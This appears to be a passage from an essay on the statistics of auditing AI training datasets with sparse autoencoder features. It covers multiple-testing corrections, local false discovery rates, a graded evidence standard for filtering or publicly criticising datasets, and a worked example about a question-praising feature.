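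Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, prove that applying this cutoff to the local false discovery rate gives the lowest expected loss of any rule that judges each test statistic separately. If acting on a false discovery is four times as bad as missing a real one, the cutoff is 20%. *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing* shows that the familiar 5% cutoff corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1, so an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of every finding is assuming, probably without noticing, that one false discovery is as bad as 19 missed ones.

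No single FDR target suits every action. The table compares four lists that the auditor could draw up in the invented audit, where 200 of the 20,000 features really differ. The last two columns give a weighted total of the mistakes, counting each less serious mistake as 1 and each more serious one as 9.

| Rule for the list | Features listed | Share false | Cost if a miss counts 9 | Cost if a false discovery counts 9 |
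|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local FDR below 90% | 366 | 66% | 930 | 2,260 |
| BH at 10% | 40 | 10% | 1,480 | 200 |
| Local FDR below 10% | 21 | 4% | 1,620 | 190 |
| List nothing | 0 | none | 1,800 | 200 |

BH at a 10% false discovery rate is much too strict for a developer deciding what to read. For a developer deciding what to delete, it is no better than deleting nothing, because each wrong deletion does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so four wrong deletions cancel the benefit of 36 right ones.

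Errors can be more serious for some features than for others. *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing* (2014) derives a rule in which the cutoff rises with the expected severity of the missed effect. Suppose a developer normally gives a false discovery a weight of 9 and a miss a weight of 1, so the cutoff is 10%. If the developer raises the weight of a miss to 10 for a feature that may reflect instructions for self-harm, the cutoff for that feature rises to 10/19, or 53%.

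### Three claims have to hold at once

So far p has covered only the difference claim, but a finding can also fail because its label is wrong or because training doesn't have the predicted effect. Suppose the difference is real with probability 0.9. If it is, the label is right with probability 0.8, and if both hold, training changes the model as predicted with probability 0.6. The finding is then wholly right with probability

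0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43

These numbers are only illustrative, but each of them sounds fairly good, and together they make the finding more likely wrong than right.

Perfect evidence for the difference claim would raise the total only to 48%, compared with 54% for the label and 72% for the training effect. This is a reason to check the label before spending weeks on stricter corrections for multiple tests.

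The label is usually the cheapest link to strengthen. Say that $200 of annotators' time raises the label's probability from 0.8 to 0.95, and $20,000 of training runs raises the training effect's from 0.6 to 0.95. The total rises by 8 points in the first case and 25 in the second, so the label check buys about 30 times as much per dollar. It should also come first. One label in five will fail, and each failure saves the price of the training runs. (Testing the difference on held-out rows is cheaper still if the auditor has already computed the activations, but there is less to gain.)

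Somebody has to check the label on the data under audit, even if its published score is high. The misleading "cryptographic keys" label that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found scored 96 out of 100.

Some actions don't require evidence for all three claims. Rewriting the annotators' instructions requires evidence only that the difference is real and the label is correct. Deleting pairs to change this model requires evidence only that deleting those particular pairs works, even if the original imbalance arose by chance.

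### The dispute over correcting for multiple tests

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether to correct for the number of tests. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the two sides mostly differ about how much harm mistakes do and who bears it. Both positions look more reasonable when matched to particular actions.

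On the strict view, only findings that survive correction deserve interpretation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls interpreting uncorrected results from a large exploratory search "simply unacceptable" without clear justification. The strictest common corrections control the family-wise error rate. Greenland and Hofman think that Bonferroni, the best known of them, makes sense only when true effects are very rare and false positives do so much harm to everyone concerned that a power of a few percent is acceptable. In the invented audit, Bonferroni's power is only 3%, which might be tolerable before a public accusation but is far too low for choosing what to read.

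Madras and colleagues favour controlling the false discovery rate (FDR). They consider the uncorrected searches they tested practically unusable where reliability matters most, but possibly still valuable elsewhere. That seems right, because a list that is 80% false is useless as a set of conclusions, but a person who can check each entry in five minutes will find a real one about every 25 minutes.

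The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Correcting reduces false positives only by missing more real effects, and Rothman argued that scientists who fear false leads too much will miss important findings. He also argued that correcting treats chance as the default explanation for whatever one observes, which undermines the point of empirical research. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that it is odd for the meaning of a result to depend on how many other tests someone ran, and recommends simply describing the tests and the reasons for them.

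Rothman predicted that leaving results uncorrected would lead to fewer errors in real data. In the invented audit of 20,000 features, if 200 differences are real, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 produces 1,030 errors (990 false discoveries and 40 misses), while Bonferroni produces about 194. If 10,000 are real, the uncorrected threshold produces 2,500 errors and Bonferroni about 9,700. Rothman's prediction therefore holds when real effects are common, but not when an audit is searching for a few odd behaviours.

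Frane rejects the claim that Bonferroni correction assumes chance explains everything, since its guarantee also holds when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Greenland and Hofman call making no formal correction "wildly impractical" in large-scale searches, because people can't intuit what thousands of tests will produce by chance. But they don't favor routine Bonferroni correction either, and prefer models that use the relationships between hypotheses to improve all the estimates together.

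*Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* argues that the number of comparisons matters less in a study of dioxin and lymphoma, which starts with a strong prior hypothesis, than in a scan of thousands of genes, which starts with few. By the same reasoning, it should matter less for an auditor who decides in advance to check whether a dataset rewards unsafe compliance than for one who notices unsafe compliance near the top of a ranked list.

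Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) argue in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* that researchers should correct if and only if they emphasise some results more *because* their p-values are small, and that the correction should cover all the tests whose results could have been emphasised in this way. Their example is a company that tests three doses of a drug, reports all three p-values and then proposes to market the one dose that reached significance. The company should correct even though it reported everything, because its recommendation singles out one result. An auditor who publishes 65,000 p-values and then filters the data for the top feature should correct for the same reason. Someone who runs the same five safety checks on every dataset and gives all five results equal weight needn't correct.

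### Letting the auditor choose the features

*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) reverses the usual procedure by letting the researcher pick any set of findings, for any reason, after seeing all the results. The method then gives an upper limit on how many of those findings are false. Goeman and Solari argue that exploration works this way in practice. A researcher might notice a theme in the findings ranked second, third and fourth and skip the first, but BH's guarantee doesn't cover a set chosen like that.

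A simple version works as follows. With m independent tests, there is at least a 95% chance that, for every whole number u at once, fewer than u of the true null hypotheses have p-values at or below

u × 0.05/m

So if s of the chosen features have p-values that small, at least s − (u − 1) of them are real. This bound holds simultaneously for every u and every set of features, so the auditor can revise the selection as often as they like. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) also emphasises this freedom.

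Say an auditor searches 65,000 features and picks out twelve that seem to concern flattery. Ten of them have p-values below 0.0000023, which is the limit for u = 3. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at least eight of the twelve really differ. (The same holds under some kinds of positive dependence between features, but not under every kind.)

So much freedom reduces statistical power. For the 11 discoveries that Carlson made in the survey experiment, the same calculation guarantees that at least two are real, whereas Carlson's method guarantees at least seven. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) welcomes the approach but warns that it has good power for a few dozen hypotheses and loses power as the number grows into the hundreds. An auditor with 65,000 features would do better to apply it to a few dozen groups of features, formed before anyone looks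 at the marks.

### Finding a concept and acting on it are different jobs

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, even if other tools are better at acting on a concept once someone has named it. In one study it cites, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's raw activations on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In another, four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model's output include a chosen concept.

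An SAE approximates the activations, so its features can't contain more information than the activations do, and usually contain less. This explains the detection results. But an SAE also provides a list of candidate concepts, which a raw activation vector doesn't.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they mention increasingly positive results, especially where cost matters. Bhalla and colleagues got mixed results with SAE detectors in their formatting experiments. Still, the safest default for an auditor is to use the feature to find a candidate concept, then build a separate detector to select which pairs to change.

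### A graded standard

The table gives a proposed standard of evidence for each of four actions. The percentages are based on rough guesses about costs, so a developer with better figures should replace them.

| Action | Error rate | Label check | Replication | Training test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read examples | Local FDR below 90% | None | None | None |
| Write an evaluation | Below 50% that the difference or the label is wrong | Read about 40 random examples from the audited data | None | None |
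| Filter or relabel unread data | Local FDR below 10%, and a gap large enough to matter | Measure the concept directly, with a human-checked sample | Held-out rows, and a second SAE if the label is in doubt | Retrain, with matched random removal as a control |
| State publicly that a dataset teaches a harmful behaviour | FWER of 5% over the whole search, or one planned test on fresh data | People who can't see the marks judge the concept | Another team or SAE, and a second starting model | At least five runs per version, with an independent measure |

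*Reading examples* requires the least evidence because a false lead wastes only a few minutes and harms nobody. The main danger is that a reader who has seen a vivid label will find support for it in almost any set of texts. Mixing in examples from a few features that don't differ, without telling the reader which they are, would show how easily the reader is persuaded.

*Writing an evaluation* takes perhaps a day. If the finding is false, the developer still has a usable test, so a mistake does moderate harm. The label matters more here than in reading, because an evaluation tests the concept in the label, and a reassuring score on the wrong concept may stop people from looking further. The developer doesn't need a training run before writing the evaluation, because that run will need the evaluation.

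*Filtering or relabelling* changes the model, and a mistake may harm people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a developer removes every pair under the label "distrust of doctors", but the feature actually responds to patients describing a missed diagnosis. Patients will get worse answers, even though the developer's benchmark scores may not change. Annotators are also affected, because the developer has overruled their judgement without asking them. Greenland and Hofman advise readers to ask who gains and who loses from a statistical recommendation, and in a case like this the answer could change the cutoff.

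Acting on a finding can have side effects even when the finding is true. As Bhalla and colleagues strengthened training against sycophancy, sycophancy never fell below its level before DPO, and general benchmark scores began to drop. In another experiment, training with one kind of activation steering made the model respond less to the refusal direction that researchers would use to steer it later.

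Filtering is fairly easy to reverse before training if the developer keeps the original file and a record of what was removed and why. Once the model is in use, reversing the filtering requires another training run. Relabelling needs more care than deleting because a wrongly flipped pair trains the model to do the opposite of what the annotator wanted.

A *public statement* is the hardest action to take back, and much of the harm from a mistaken one falls on the people who made the dataset. But silence also has a downside if other developers are about to train on harmful data. The auditor can tell the dataset's maintainers privately while the tests are still running, or publish a narrower claim. Anyone can check the claim "In 300 of these 10,000 pairs, the chosen response complies with a dangerous request" by reading those 300 pairs, whereas "This dataset teaches models to comply" requires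 all the evidence in the last row.

The claim that Dolci weakens refusals nearly meets this standard, but nobody ran the control with random removal. The evidence on fan fiction supports only the claims that Dolci contains it and that the behaviour grew after DPO.

### Rare harms

A strict standard of evidence can cause an auditor to miss a rare harm. If only ten pairs in a dataset concern ways to hide an eating disorder, and the chosen response helps the user do so in eight of them, the result won't be statistically significant after correction for 65,000 tests. An auditor who reports only significant features will therefore leave it out.

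But the developer doesn't need a p-value here, because someone can read all ten pairs and decide that eight of the marks are wrong. That judgement is about eight particular responses, so it doesn't depend on whether the feature differs across the dataset, whether its label is exact, or whether annotators generally favour such responses. The third row of the table is for changes to data that nobody has read, where the decision has to rely on statistics.

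Reading is limited because an auditor can read only what the search returns. For serious harms, it therefore makes sense to list the concepts in advance, search for each directly, and read the results, however weak the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

### Feature 3518, from list to decision

Feature 3518 had a p-value of 0.00003 in an audit of 65,000 features. Suppose four features have p-values between 0.00002 and 0.00004. Chance alone would produce about 1.3 in that range, so the local FDR is roughly a third. That is far below 90%, so the auditor reads 40 random pairs in which only one response activates the feature. That response praises the question in 33 pairs and opens cheerfully in some other way in the other seven. The auditor writes a definition that covers only praise for the question or for asking it.

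The probability that the difference is real and the label is correct is now about 0.67 × 0.8, or 54%, which is just enough to justify an evaluation. The developer writes 400 everyday questions and counts the replies that open with praise. The starting model opens with praise in 12% of its replies.

Next, the developer orders another 10,000 pairs from the same supplier and tests only this feature on them. The gap is 0.9 points, smaller than the original 1.4, as expected from the winner's curse, but still significant and in the same direction. It stays about the same when the developer looks only at pairs with responses of similar length. If a real difference would pass the repeat test 80% of the time and a chance one 2.5% of the time, the probability that the difference is real rises from 67% to about 98%. The developer then measures praise directly, using a language model corrected with a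 human-labelled sample, and finds a gap of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). The developer might now judge the label 95% likely to be right.

If the probability of the training effect is still 0.6, the probability that the whole finding is right is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 56%. The developer wants to delete the 1,100 pairs in which only the chosen response praises the question, and thinks that deleting them needlessly would be four times as bad as leaving the flattery in. Deletion is therefore justified only if the chance that the finding is wrong is below 20%, and the current 44% is too high.

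If the developer does nothing, there is a 56% chance of shipping a more flattering model. If avoiding that is worth $50,000, a perfect test would be worth up to $28,000. Fifteen training runs at $1,000 each would cost only $15,000, so the developer goes ahead with five runs on all the pairs, five with the flagged pairs removed, and five with matched random pairs removed.

Models trained on all the pairs praise the question in 19% of replies, compared with 18% for models trained without the random pairs and 13% for models trained without the flagged ones. Every run without the flagged pairs has a lower praise rate than every run in the control group, which gives a p-value of 0.008. General benchmark scores haven't changed. The developer deletes the flagged pairs, keeps a copy, and sends the supplier the definition and the counts. It makes no public statement, because it has tested only one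 starting model and no outside team has repeated the work.

Had the rates been 18% and 18%, the developer would have kept the pairs and the evaluation, and looked elsewhere for the cause.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can apply a standard like this only if the report contains the necessary facts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks interpretability researchers to state their null hypotheses, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims, though it exempts work that only generates hypotheses. For an audit that somebody may act on, the report should include:

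- The dataset version, the number of pairs, what counts as one independent observation, and which pairs the auditor set aside before looking.
- The reader model, layer, SAE, pooling rule and cutoffs, and which of these the auditor fixed in advance. Carlson notes that with a public SAE, anyone can see if a researcher has left some features out.
- The number of hypotheses tested, including every version of the audit that the auditor tried and abandoned. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) treats each additional way of analysing the same question as another test.
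- Results for all the features, with effect sizes and p-values, and how people chose the ones that the report discusses.
- What the same audit finds after random swaps of the marks.
- For each highlighted finding, the gap in data that played no part in choosing it, with a margin of error.
- The written definition of each concept, how well the label fits on the audited data, and examples where it fails.
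- Every training run and every attempted fix, including the ones that didn't work. A "best of five" result means little without the other four.
- Whether each claim concerns a difference, a concept or an effect of training, and which other explanations remain open.
- The assumed costs of acting wrongly and of missing a real problem, who chose those figures, and whether that person's employer sells the audit.
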